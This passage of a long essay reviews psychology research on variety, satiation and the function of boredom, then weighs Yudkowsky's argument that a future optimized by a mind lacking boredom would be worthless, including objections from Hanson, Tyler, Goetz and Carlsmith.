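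*A Variety of Effects*, a draft re-analysis by Brown and Feinberg (2004), suggests that variety may have had some benefit at the time after all. It used data from one of these experiments, in which 59 people rated each of 12 songs out of 100. They then made 20 choices, ten from a menu of three songs and ten from a menu that also included three songs they liked less. They chose the best song available 50% of the time from the short menu but only 35% of the time from the long one. People therefore listened to worse songs when they had the longer menu, which made that menu look worse.

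Brown and Feinberg used a statistical model to separate how the menu affected what people chose from how it affected their enjoyment of it. They estimated that people rated the same song about 12 points higher when they had chosen it from six songs instead of three. A longer menu might therefore make each song more enjoyable while also leading people to choose worse songs, and remembering the greater enjoyment could explain why they look back on variety fondly. But the estimate depends on how well the model captures why people chose each song. Someone who picked an unlikely song from the long menu may have been in the mood for it, and would have rated it highly on any menu.

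The re-analysis also found that people were more likely to choose a song the more often they had already chosen it, even though they enjoyed it a little less each time. Some people may therefore have repeated songs too often while others switched too soon.

### Four answers to the same question

An optimizer would get a different estimate of the right amount of variety for someone depending on whether it used that person's plans, choices, enjoyment or memory.

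| What it records | How much variety it would provide |
|---|---|
| Plans made in advance | A lot, even when the occasions are far apart |
| Choices made at the time | Less when the occasions are further apart |
| Enjoyment at the time | A lot when one item follows another without a break, and little when there are long enough gaps |
| Memory afterwards | More than people enjoyed at the time |

Suppose a woman is planning a month of dinners for her brother. If she asks him on the first what he wants for the whole month, he may request soup, curry and fish as well as lasagne, but if she asks him each evening, he may choose lasagne every few days. After a month of choosing each evening, he might still remember the dinners as monotonous and ask for more variety the next month.

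Like enjoyment, the other three measures are relevant to his welfare. Memories can be pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, and they affect what people choose to do again. They probably also affect life satisfaction, since someone rating a whole life has to rely on memory. An annual survey could therefore favour a more varied menu than a daily record of how much he enjoyed his dinner would, and both could be accurate.

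Someone choosing for other people should be most wary of planning the variety herself. Read and Loewenstein describe a party at which the host had bought several kinds of good beer. Guests quickly finished one kind, the host's favourite, and left a lot of the others. The host had overestimated how much variety her guests wanted, and people make the same mistake when they buy for themselves.

The sister could avoid this by keeping several dishes in the freezer and asking her brother each evening which he wants. She would need to buy some variety, but he would not have to eat a dish he didn't want because it was planned for that day. This would also suit him if his tastes changed unpredictably from day to day.

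His health could be a reason to plan further ahead. Read and Loewenstein suggest that people who choose many meals together may eat a more varied diet, which nutritionists recommend. If he would choose lasagne four nights a week when asked each evening, a menu he chose on Sunday might be better for him, even if he enjoyed it less.

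## What is boredom for?

The sister could give her brother exactly as much variety as he enjoys and still find him bored every afternoon. A bored person wants to be engaged in something, and a freezer full of different dinners may not give him that. Many psychologists think that boredom, like pain, is unpleasant for a reason, and that it helps people leave activities that no longer do them much good. They disagree about what makes an activity worth leaving, and their answers imply different remedies for the brother's boredom.

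### Four proposals

In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that boredom reflects opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a person could be doing. People can do only a few demanding things at once, so someone reading a dull report has to give up a walk. On this theory, the same report becomes more boring when the sun comes out, because the walk becomes more appealing.

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people get bored by activities that teach them nothing useful. Someone who dislikes such activities will explore more, which may leave them worse off now but help them make better choices later.

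Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson argued in 2018 that people get bored when they can't keep their attention on an activity or can't see the point of it. A night guard may think his job is important and still be bored because nothing happens to hold his attention. A student may concentrate easily on an exercise and still be bored because it seems pointless.

In *On the Function of Boredom*, Bench and Lench (2013) note that emotions fade, and argue that boredom pushes people towards a new goal once the happiness of reaching the last one has worn off. After a honeymoon, for example, a couple may tire of lounging about together and go back to work. Since almost any change would relieve boredom, it could also lead people to unpleasant experiences, as when a driver in slow traffic stares at a wrecked car. In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, Elpidorou expresses bored people's desire as "Do something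 else!", and notes that they often don't know what else they want to do.

| Proposal | What makes an activity boring | What should relieve the boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | There is something better to do | Doing the better thing, or no longer having it in view |
| Information | There is nothing to learn, or no way to learn it | Something the person can get better at |
| Attention and meaning | The person can't concentrate or sees no point | An easier or harder task, or a reason to do it |
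| New goals | Feelings about the present goal have faded | Almost any change, even an unpleasant one |

All four treat boredom as useful for what it leads to, so they leave open whether novelty is worth having for its own sake.

Danckert and Elpidorou, in *In search of boredom*, try to combine these ideas. They suggest that people get bored when their engagement in an activity doesn't match what they want and expect. A detective novel on the beach is enough for someone who hopes to relax, but not for someone anxious to finish a piece of work. Their account fits nearly all the findings below, partly because researchers can always suppose afterwards that a bored person wanted something more engaging. A proper test, which Danckert and Elpidorou recommend, would set people's expectations before giving them a task.

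### Certainty, noise and learning

The information account makes the most exact predictions, and a guessing game shows how it works. Each machine in the game produces numbers from 0 to 100, and a player earns more points the closer her guess is to the next one. One machine displays each number before she guesses it. Another is equally likely to produce any number. A third produces numbers that scatter around 70, with a standard deviation of 5.

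Suppose she begins each game by guessing 50. With the random machine, she can do no better than to go on guessing 50. With the third machine, she does best to guess the average of the numbers she has seen so far. Her average errors would be:

| Machine | 1st guess | 2nd guess | 11th guess | 30th guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displays each number in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any number equally likely | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
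| Numbers scatter around 70 | 20 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

On the information account, a game interests her while her errors are shrinking, whatever their size. Her errors with the first machine are already zero, and her errors with the random machine are large but will never shrink. Only the third machine gives her anything to learn. Even that game should soon become dull, because she learns most of what there is to know from the first number, and the variation after that is only noise.

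This distinction also matters for theories in which the brain works to keep its prediction errors small. Taken literally, they imply that people should prefer the machine that displays its numbers, or sit in a dark room where nothing unexpected can happen. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that boredom depends partly on how fast errors are shrinking, which would explain why people leave the room.

Geana and colleagues had 25 Princeton undergraduates play 24 games of this kind, with 30 guesses in each, and regularly rate how bored they were. The students found the games that displayed their numbers most boring, the random games less boring, and the learnable games least boring. They also tended to be less bored in games where their errors shrank more. In all three types of game, they grew more bored over time.

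In a second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start another, which the computer picked at random. A game could last up to 100 guesses, but nobody stayed that long. The students stayed longest in the learnable games and left the other two kinds about equally early. The game that displayed its numbers guaranteed a perfect score on every turn, and part of their pay depended on their score, so they gave up money to leave it.

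These results support the information account, but the groups were small, and some of the reported statistics don't match the stated number of participants. The random game was less boring than the one that displayed its numbers, which the theory doesn't predict. Perhaps the students needed time to work out that the numbers were random.

A bigger problem is that the attention account makes the same predictions. Copying a number already on the screen is too easy to hold anyone's attention, and predicting random numbers is impossibly hard. Westgate and Wilson found that people were bored by tasks that were too easy or too hard for them, and that a dull task bored people less when it earned money for charity. The information account doesn't explain the effect of the donation, because people learned nothing new about the task from it.

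The attention account also has a problem, since a wandering mind may be a result of boredom instead of its cause. In a study described by Danckert and Elpidorou, people did a long task that required constant attention. Early lapses predicted later boredom, but as the task went on, boredom also predicted later lapses.

*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* reports four experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two buttons and tended to avoid the one that led to more monotonous stimulation. This supports the claim that people avoid situations with too little information, but not the claim that they also avoid noise.

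### Boredom as a calculation

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turned the information account into a mathematical model. An activity is worth the reward a person expects from it plus the value of what they might learn from it. It is rarely possible to calculate the second part exactly, but Agrawal and colleagues give a common approximation:

value of an activity = expected reward + √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*)

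Here *n* is how many times the person has done any of the available activities, *nᵢ* is how many times they have done this one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a woman has done 90 crosswords and 10 sudokus, and expects a reward of 0.8 from a crossword and 0.3 from a sudoku. The learning bonus is 0.32 for crosswords and 0.96 for sudokus, so the totals are 1.12 and 1.26, and she picks a sudoku. After four sudokus that are as good as she expected, the sudoku total has fallen to 1.11, and she goes back to crosswords.

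She switches even though she hasn't tired of crosswords. The bonus for whichever puzzle she neglects keeps growing, so she will return to sudokus now and then, however much better she thinks crosswords are. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, her boredom with crosswords would reflect the value of learning more about something else.

They similarly treat mental fatigue as reflecting the value of a pause, during which the brain can go over past experience to improve later decisions. This would explain why boredom makes people want to do something different, while fatigue makes them want to rest. They cite experiments by William Helton and Paul Russell, who interrupted people during a task that required them to keep watch for something. People did best afterwards if they had rested, and worst if they had continued without a break. Among those who did another task during the break, people did best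 when that task had least in common with the first.

The model shows that something like boredom could help a person do better in the long run. But even if people switched between puzzles as the formula predicts, this would not prove that boredom comes from this calculation, because boredom with quite different causes could lead to the same switching.

### The effect of having something better to do

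According to the opportunity-cost account, the same activity should be more boring when there is an attractive alternative. Geana and colleagues tested this with 40 students who spent 20 minutes choosing between two options that gave varying numbers of points. Students who knew they would watch an entertaining video afterward rated the task as more boring than those who knew they would have to count the words in an article about mathematical typography.

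Danckert and Elpidorou describe a similar experiment in which people sat in a room with nothing to do but think. Some rooms were empty, while others contained things like a half-finished Lego model that participants were not allowed to touch. People were more bored in the rooms with objects, and many participants broke the rules by playing with the objects or by getting up and pacing.

These experiments are good evidence that alternatives affect boredom, but boredom couldn't lead people to anything better in either experiment unless they cheated. The students had to wait for the video however bored they were. Geana and colleagues suggest that people form a general impression of how good the alternatives are and apply it even where it doesn't help. If so, the view from the house by the sea could make the brother's afternoons worse on days when nobody can take him to the beach.

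Danckert and Elpidorou explain the Lego result differently, arguing that the objects made people expect to be entertained. They also object that opportunity cost doesn't distinguish boredom from effort or fatigue, since all three could make people want to stop what they are doing.

Students who found Geana and colleagues' task more boring also explored more, choosing the option they knew less about more often. This was true only when they had six choices left and could use what they learned, not when they had one. We would expect this if boredom encouraged useful exploration. But the researchers didn't manipulate boredom, so the students who were more bored may just have cared less about their scores.

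### Alone with a button

The best-known experiment on how much people dislike having nothing to do comes from *Just think* (2014), a report of 11 studies by Timothy Wilson and colleagues. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. Fifty-five undergraduates felt a mild electric shock, and 76% said they would pay not to feel it again. Each was then told to entertain themselves with their thoughts and left alone for 15 minutes with a button that would deliver the shock. Twenty-five pressed it at least once, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. Most of these pressed it once or twice, but one student pressed it 190 times.

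Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would rather shock themselves than be left alone with their thoughts. *Is thinking really aversive?* objects that most participants never shocked themselves and only 17% did so more than twice. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent almost all of the time thinking. Data Colada, a blog that checks the evidence behind well-known studies, argues that participants in this research generally enjoyed being alone with their thoughts.

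The students who shocked themselves were also no more bored than those who didn't, which weakens the experiment as evidence about boredom. Most said they had pressed the button because they were interested in what the shock would feel like or do to them.

Eder and colleagues tested this explanation by giving 70 people four buttons, for a mild, medium, strong or random shock. They set the medium shock at a level each person found slightly painful. Sixty-two people shocked themselves, and most tried all four kinds. The typical number of shocks was ten. If people only wanted a distraction from their thoughts, they should have kept to the mild button. In later experiments, people gave themselves strong shocks even when another button gave a mild shock or none. Helping them think of something pleasant didn't stop them either. Curiosity explains these choices better than a wish to escape thinking.

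Boredom may still have played a part. In the first of these experiments, people who were more bored gave themselves more shocks, though the correlation was modest (about 0.3). Danckert and Elpidorou cite better evidence, from experiments in which researchers made some participants bored and others sad. The bored participants shocked themselves more often than the sad ones.

Boredom and curiosity are hard to tell apart because both can lead to the same action. *Boredom and curiosity* suggests that boredom drives people away from situations with little information, while curiosity draws them to a particular source of it. Someone could press the button first out of boredom, wanting anything to happen, and then out of curiosity about the strong shock. The review recommends that researchers ask people about both feelings instead of inferring them from behavior.

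People also seem willing to make a mental effort to avoid having nothing to do. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* reports 12 studies in which people repeatedly chose between a demanding task, such as doing simple sums, and one that took no effort, such as watching a computer do the work. They showed little sign of avoiding the demanding task, and some hint of preferring it. This suggests that people might not welcome being spared every chore.

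### Does acting on boredom help?

If these theories are right, unrewarding situations cause boredom, boredom makes people change what they are doing, and the change is usually for the better. Good experimental evidence supports the first two claims. Researchers mostly infer the third from mathematical models and from ideas about what would have helped people survive and learn.

Machine learning research gives the inference some support. Geana and colleagues cite work suggesting that programs can learn better and earn more reward in the long run if they assign less value to overfamiliar options. Danckert and Elpidorou add that a robot capable of boredom might learn more independently but work less efficiently.

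People often respond to boredom in ways that don't relieve it. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) reported seven experiments on skipping through videos and articles. In the first, 140 adults had ten minutes to watch each of two sets of videos, one interesting and one boring. They typically skipped to the next video four times in the interesting set and eight times in the boring one, so boredom makes people switch.

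The researchers then asked students how bored they would be if they could skip and if they couldn't. Most expected to be less bored if they could, and 81% preferred to have the option. In the remaining experiments, participants tried both. They rated their boredom from 1 to 7:

| | Could not skip | Could skip |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of 231 students | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| 159 students, skipping between videos | 3.26 | 3.72 |
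| 166 students, skipping within a video | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| 174 students on YouTube | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| 178 adults, skipping between articles | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 175 adults, skipping between videos | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Being able to skip made the students slightly more bored, though they had expected it to make them much less bored. Museum visitors made a similar mistake when they expected a second look at an exhibit to be dull. The experiments with a wider range of adults found no increase in boredom from skipping. In the experiment with articles, people were more bored by whichever condition came second, which may have hidden a small difference. So it is safer to conclude that skipping doesn't relieve boredom than that it generally makes it worse.

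In the last experiment, the adults rated the opportunity cost as higher when they could skip (3.71 against 3.18), but they were no more bored. This counts against Tam and Inzlicht's suspicion that the option to skip bored the students by reminding them of what else they could be watching. Another possible explanation is that skipping makes it harder to become absorbed in anything. Being able to skip made the students less absorbed in the two experiments where the researchers chose their videos.

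Bored people sometimes choose worse experiences for the sake of a change. In research that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, people bored by a series of pleasant things tended to choose something unpleasant next, and people bored by unpleasant things tended to choose something pleasant. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) reports on three experiments from the journal *Emotion* in which bored people were more likely to choose novel experiences, even unpleasant ones. Bench and Lench predicted this. They argue that seeking unpleasant experiences can still be useful, because nobody would find out what lies across a dangerous river without trying to cross it.

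Yet boredom doesn't seem to make people more willing to gamble. Bench and Lench expected it to make people prefer risk, but *Does boredom affect economic risk preferences* found no effect on people's choices between safe and risky options. The experiments were precise enough to rule out even a small effect when people made a single choice, but not when they made a series of choices. The bored people who choose something unpleasant may therefore want a new experience rather than danger.

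Short experiments may also underestimate the benefits of boredom. A student who leaves an easy game loses points within minutes, and in an hour's session she has no time to profit from anything she discovers. Outside the laboratory, someone bored with a job may take two years to find a better one. To find out whether boredom helps in such cases, researchers would have to follow bored people for much longer and compare those who made a change with similar people who did not.

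### Being prone to boredom

Besides boredom as a passing state, psychologists study boredom proneness, a lasting tendency to be bored often and intensely, which they usually measure with questionnaires. Tam and Inzlicht associate it with depression, anxiety, stress and lower life satisfaction, and Bench and Lench add gambling, drug and alcohol abuse, binge eating and dropping out of school. According to Danckert and Elpidorou, people prone to boredom were more likely to break social distancing rules during the pandemic.

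These correlations don't show that boredom caused the problems. Depression can make everything seem dull, and someone who can't concentrate may be bored at school and also more likely to drop out. We also can't learn much from them about passing boredom, which Bench and Lench warn may be quite different from a tendency to get bored. Similarly, pain protects most people from injury but does little for someone whose back has hurt every day for ten years.

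Studies that follow the same people from hour to hour avoid some of these difficulties, because a person's character doesn't change over a few hours. Tam and Inzlicht cite one in which workers were more likely to use their phones when they were bored, but were more bored after using them. Even so, their boredom might have increased without the phones.

Boredom proneness is also a problem for the theory that boredom makes people act. If the theory is right, people who are bored most often should be the quickest to find something else to do, but Danckert and Elpidorou note that they often do nothing about their boredom. *A Failure to Launch* suggests that they may be less willing to make the effort a new activity requires, or may need a much larger reward before it seems worthwhile. Danckert and Elpidorou propose that they may find only a narrow range of things engaging, or misjudge how engaged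 they are. Researchers still need to test these ideas.

The sister therefore has to find out whether her brother is bored only in the afternoons or has been easily bored for most of his life. If it is only the afternoons, she could try a different remedy each week. She could teach him chess, which he can keep improving at, give him harder crosswords, ask him to cook for a neighbour who depends on the meal, or close the curtains so that he can't see the beach. If he has always been easily bored, none of these might help, and it would then be worth asking a doctor whether he is depressed.

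## Would a future optimized without boredom be worthless?

The best-known argument that novelty matters for its own sake comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that advanced systems could be catastrophic. He made it in two essays published eleven days apart in January 2009. The first, *In Praise of Boredom*, lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would take away most of the future's value. The second, *Value is Fragile*, describes what a future without boredom might be like.

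Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" asks readers to imagine a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, so it doesn't mind doing the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time, as far into space as it could reach.

### The argument

Yudkowsky did not number his premises, but his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People want a steady supply of new experiences for its own sake.
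2. Evolution gave people this desire because it made their ancestors explore. People now have it whether or not exploring pays, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception.
3. An ideal optimizer doesn't need the desire. It explores only while it expects to gain by exploring, and then keeps using the best option it has found.
4. An optimizer with every human value except the desire for novelty would therefore find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.
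5. That future would be worth almost nothing.

To illustrate how an ideal optimizer explores, he used a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put a lot of effort into finding better methods. As the improvements got smaller, it would search less and produce more, always by the best method it knew.

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that losing any one of several human values, though not just any value, would ruin the future. Boredom is one of his examples. In another, people constantly feel that they have made a discovery or found the perfect partner, but none of it is real. In a third, machines make real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. He concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something that has inherited human values in detail steers it.

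### What counts as doing the same thing again

The sister needed to know whether cannelloni would be a change from lasagne. Yudkowsky offers a general answer to such questions. Playing one level of a video game forever would be repetition, even if the colours changed slightly each time. But nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with living under the same laws of physics. Getting bored with thinking would be a disaster. For example, a physicist who tired of changing her mind in response to evidence, and believed an internet forum instead, would stop discovering anything.

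He concludes that sameness does no harm at a very low level, in processes such as breathing that people can't avoid repeating and that support everything else. It is also harmless at a very high level, in activities such as thinking, which leave room for endless variety. He thinks people should look for novelty between these levels, in things such as games and works of art. Roughly, he counts something as new if it offers an insight the person doesn't already have.

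Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer to show why the level at which a mind looks for novelty matters. Every game seems different to the computer, but if it could watch its own program run, it would see the same few steps at every move and might find all chess the same. He thinks a mind that could edit itself could reasonably exempt such steps from boredom, just as people don't get bored of breathing.

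Some readers of *In Praise of Boredom* proposed the simpler rule that people don't get bored with things they do to achieve something else. Players of Super Mario press the jump button thousands of times without tiring of it because they are trying to get somewhere. The rule would cover both breathing and thinking. But it doesn't fit Geana and colleagues' guessing games, in which students were most bored by the game that guaranteed a perfect score and therefore the most pay.

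Yudkowsky's account explains that result, because the students had nothing to learn from the game. It explains other results less well. People tire of the colour of the M&M's they have been eating, and they briefly enjoy popcorn more when they eat it with chopsticks, though a new colour or utensil teaches them little. He accepts that real boredom probably depends partly on such surface features, but says he is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run. Experiments can neither refute nor support that kind of account.

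What a powerful optimizer did would depend heavily on how novelty was defined. If a new colour were enough to make a game count as new, the optimizer could meet any demand for novelty by recolouring one level forever. Too strict a standard might lead it to change everything so often that nobody had time to get good at anything.

### Is this only one person's taste?

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog, asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money and status. If they want a new car every year, they want it as a sign of success, not because they hope to learn anything from it.

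One reply was that these lives are less repetitive than they look, since even people who do the same job for decades don't eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema. Another reader made Hanson's case with video games, contrasting people who happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the latest instalment of Final Fantasy, a series of long adventures. Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that regular players notice finer details each time, and that playing against friends makes every race different. Someone then objected that if watching the same film again can count as novelty, the word no longer has its ordinary meaning.

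The experiments support something in between. People seem to need less novelty than they plan for, as with the students' snacks, and they can find some of it in familiar things, as museum visitors did when they revisited an exhibit. But none of this suggests that anyone would be content with a single moment forever, and people soon tire of even a favourite song played without a break. Hanson's objection gives us good reason to doubt that everyone needs a steady stream of new insights, but much less reason to think that people would accept no novelty at all.

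His remark about status raises the harder question of whether people want novelty for its own sake or for something it brings. Most of O'Brien's participants would accept less money to avoid repeating a virtual tour, and bored people chose new experiences even when these were unpleasant. But the people on the tour probably expected the repeat to be duller, so they may have wanted only enjoyment, and bored people may just want an unpleasant feeling to stop.

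The most suggestive evidence is that people looked back more fondly on varied sequences of songs, which they had enjoyed less at the time. They may have valued the variety for something besides pleasure, but they may also have misremembered the pleasure. A better test would offer people a choice between a repeat and something new, when they knew they would enjoy both equally and learn nothing useful from either, and see whether they would still pay for the new thing.

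The evolutionary premise can't settle whether people value novelty for its own sake. The comparison with contraception works because couples still want sex when they know it won't produce a child. Researchers would need similar evidence that people still want novelty when they know it will bring them neither pleasure nor useful knowledge.

### Would any capable optimizer get bored anyway?

Tim Tyler, another reader, argued that nobody would need to build boredom into a capable optimizer. An agent that gets stuck doing one thing misses better options, so almost any agent that is good at reaching its goals will avoid getting stuck. A gold-mining machine would keep digging profitable holes, but it would abandon unproductive research. In Tyler's view, Yudkowsky's optimizer repeats itself only because it has nothing left to search for.

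The formula for choosing between crosswords and sudokus, from Agrawal and colleagues, gives an idea of how much exploring such an agent would do. Suppose that a woman always gets a reward of 0.8 from a crossword and 0.3 from a sudoku. If she follows the formula, she will keep trying sudokus in case she has misjudged them, but more and more rarely:

| Puzzles done so far | Sudokus among them | Share |
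|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 13 | 13% |
| 1,000 | about 36 | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | about 108 | 0.01% |

Tyler is right that she never stops exploring completely, but she spends nearly all her time on crosswords, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. She would explore more if the rewards kept changing, or if there were always new kinds of puzzle to try. Tyler thinks a real optimizer would be in that position for a very long time, since even learning how best to spread through the galaxy would take experiments on an enormous scale.

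An optimizer's exploring would not necessarily give anyone a varied life, however long it lasted. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever made, while machines without consciousness search for a better one. The players' lives would stay the same until the machines found it. So although Tyler's argument gives good reason to expect an optimizer to keep trying new methods, it gives little reason to expect it to give people new experiences.

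Phil Goetz accepted that a mind without rivals could lose its dislike of repetition, but argued that minds in competition would keep it. He compared animals that seem not to mind boredom, such as spiders, sea urchins and most fish, with those that suffer from it, such as parrots, dogs and humans. The animals that suffer tend to have larger brains, longer lives and fewer young, and to live in more varied conditions, so they have to learn during their lifetimes. If intelligent agents kept competing, they would keep changing one another's surroundings, so they would have to keep learning. Goetz concluded that it would be safer to preserve the conditions that produce curiosity and affection than to write down human values and program them into a machine.

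His comparison is weak evidence, because he judged which animals don't mind boredom mainly by how little they move. An alligator may lie still to save energy. Competition would also reward only the learning that helps an agent win, and that learning might be narrow and joyless.

Still, Yudkowsky may not disagree with him about evolution. He appears to have written, in a comment on *Value is Fragile*, that the chance of an evolved alien species having something like human boredom is "medium", while the chance for a paperclip maximizer is "low". If so, they mostly disagree about whether a single optimizer will ever become so powerful that it no longer has to compete. Another reader made the same point, that an optimizer can pursue one goal relentlessly only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Research on boredom can't tell us whether any optimizer will do that.

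### Whose experience would it repeat?

Even an all-powerful optimizer would not necessarily repeat the best experience. Suppose one took over the care of the brother and aimed only at how much he enjoyed his days, placing no value on novelty itself. If it predicted satiation correctly, it would not serve lasagne every night, because by Thursday he would enjoy something else more. It would also take breaks from his favourite songs and find him something to learn in the afternoons, since being bored feels bad.

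For people as they are now, an objective that leaves out novelty can still lead to a varied life, as long as it counts enjoyment fully and rests on good forecasts of what people will enjoy. If enjoyment is all that matters, leaving novelty out of the objective does no harm under these conditions.

Yudkowsky's optimizer could get around satiation by changing or replacing the person who has the experience. It could alter the brother so that he never tired of lasagne, erase his memory after every dinner, or create a new mind each time to taste lasagne for the first time. In a spoken version of the argument, Yudkowsky describes an AI that takes stars apart to build civilizations of minds, all having the same thrilling experience. An optimizer that counted only enjoyment would have no reason to stop, and better forecasts would not change its plan.

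But Yudkowsky's premise is about an optimizer with every human value except the desire for novelty, and enjoyment is only one of those values. People also care about learning, friendship and bringing up children. Yudkowsky's own description of a good future includes learning, discovering and choosing freely. People can't make the same discovery twice unless they forget it, and bringing up a child takes years, so an optimizer that valued these things would have to let a life go on long enough for them to happen. It might then repeat a whole eighty-year life, full of friendships and discoveries, in one new mind after another.

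| What the optimizer repeats | Would anyone be bored? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| One wonderful hour, for an ordinary person who remembers it | Yes, very soon | Most of the enjoyment, and everything that takes longer than an hour |
| One wonderful hour, for a person altered never to tire | No | Everything that takes longer than an hour |
| One wonderful hour, for a new mind each time | No | Everything that takes longer than an hour |
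| One rich life of eighty years, for a new mind each time | No | Any difference between one life and the next |

The single-hour versions are disturbing partly because they lack much more than novelty. In the whole-life version, everyone has as much variety as a fortunate person has today, and only the differences between people are missing. It is much less obvious that this future would be worthless.

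Whether a future optimized without boredom would be worthless depends on how much a second identical life is worth. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* considers an organisation that runs many copies of one person and must choose between two options, one of which could force it to shut them all down. The organisation's version of utilitarianism rates the options as equally good. The essay argues that the safer one is better because extra copies add little value as long as one survives. As further evidence, it notes that people see little value in a universe filled with copies of one mind.

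But every copy would enjoy its life as much as the first one did. If the first life is well worth living, it seems strange to say that the thousandth adds almost nothing. Someone could reasonably find both views plausible, and the thought experiment gives us no way to choose between them.

### Poorer or worthless?

Some people don't think even the hour-long versions would be worthless. One reader of *Value is Fragile* rejected the intuition outright. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no objection to a future of pure pleasure, once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), reports that several of his friends hold values that would allow endless repetition of the best experience, though he admits that his social circle is unusual.

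A hedonist would say that a mind that enjoys the same hour forever has an excellent life. The answer is less clear under desire theories. The repeated minds might have everything they want, and so lack nothing from their own point of view, but people alive today may want a different kind of future. An objective list that included variety would probably also include pleasure, so the repeated future would be worse than it could have been, but not worthless.

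One defender of Yudkowsky replied to Tyler that asking why a boring future would be bad is like asking why water is H₂O. On this view, being interesting is part of what it means for a future to be good. This clarifies the position but gives people who don't already share the intuition no reason to accept it.

The intuition may also come from the dangers of being stuck in a loop in real life, where someone could not notice a fire or find out that she had chosen the wrong moment to repeat. The thought experiment rules out such dangers by assuming that the optimizer has found the best experience and can protect it, but people may still feel some of the alarm that an unsafe loop would deserve.

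Calling the repeated future "worthless" is also a stronger claim than calling it a great waste. If that future has no value, someone choosing between it and an empty universe should have no reason to prefer either. But many people who dislike the thought of endless repetition would probably still choose a universe with some happiness in it.

### How exact do an optimizer's values have to be?

Yudkowsky uses boredom to support a wider claim, that small errors in an optimizer's values can destroy nearly all the value of the future. Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this claim is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a poor guide once people aim at it. Two objectives can give similar results across ordinary options but have completely different best options when there is no limit on what the optimizer can choose.

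Suppose a care home manager forgets about boredom when choosing a programme of activities. If she picks from ten programmes that other homes already use, she may end up with a little too much bingo, but all ten were designed for people who get bored. If she could plan every minute from scratch, and bingo scored highest in her first survey, she might fill the whole year with it. The same mistake does far more damage when she has more options.

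Carlsmith stresses that this is not a proof, since it doesn't explain when or why two objectives diverge. He also cites Katja Grace, who writes on AI risk, and her point that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific kinds of error. Leaving out boredom removes a value completely, which is not obviously a small mistake. Creating minds that get bored slightly less easily than people do would be a smaller one, and one reader of *In Praise of Boredom* thought such minds could still be worth having. An error in defining novelty could be worse, as with the optimizer that recolours one level forever.

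Forbidding repetition would not be enough either. An optimizer could fill the universe with the digits of pi, which never settle into a repeating pattern, but that universe would be no better than one full of paperclips. Novelty seems to matter only when it is part of something else that people value, such as enjoyment or understanding.

Carlsmith argues that if Yudkowsky is right that small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimization, then differences between people's values should be disastrous too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, have much in common. But with unlimited power, Carlsmith suggests, the classical utilitarians would aim for a universe of bliss and the negative utilitarians for an empty one. By the same reasoning, Carlsmith's friends who accept endless repetition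 would be little better than paperclip maximizers to Yudkowsky.

People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them can remake the world alone. Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem is largely about the balance of power. He also thinks someone who cares about people would need a share of that power, because a universe divided between a maker of staples and a maker of thumbtacks might be no better for people than one full of paperclips.

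A capable optimizer might also achieve nearly all of its objective with a small part of the available resources and gain little by taking the rest. If so, leaving boredom out of its objective might do only limited harm.

### The part of the argument that survives

A narrower version of Yudkowsky's argument holds up well. Suppose an optimizer values enjoyment but not variety, discovery or anything else that takes time, and suppose it can alter people or create new minds and nobody can stop it. It would then have good reason to fill the future with copies of one experience. This would not be a mistake by its own standards, so it would not change course as it learned more. Most people would probably see that future as a terrible loss, even if some hedonists would not.

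The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that any optimizer that doesn't value novelty would produce a worthless future. If it had to work with people as they are now, it would have to provide variety, because people satiate and get bored. If it also valued friendship and discovery, it would have to allow for long and eventful lives. Nobody has yet shown that people value novelty apart from what it brings them.

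The sister is in the easier position because she can't create a new brother every evening who has never tasted lasagne. As long as she pays attention to how her brother feels and predicts it well, she can give him a varied life without deciding whether variety is good in itself.

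## How large are the errors of an optimizer that ignores satiation and adaptation?

An optimizer that predicts people's feelings badly can overestimate how much they will benefit from its plan, and it can also choose a worse plan than it could have chosen. Simple models give a rough idea of how large each error might be, and they show that a forecast can be far too high even when the plan is good.

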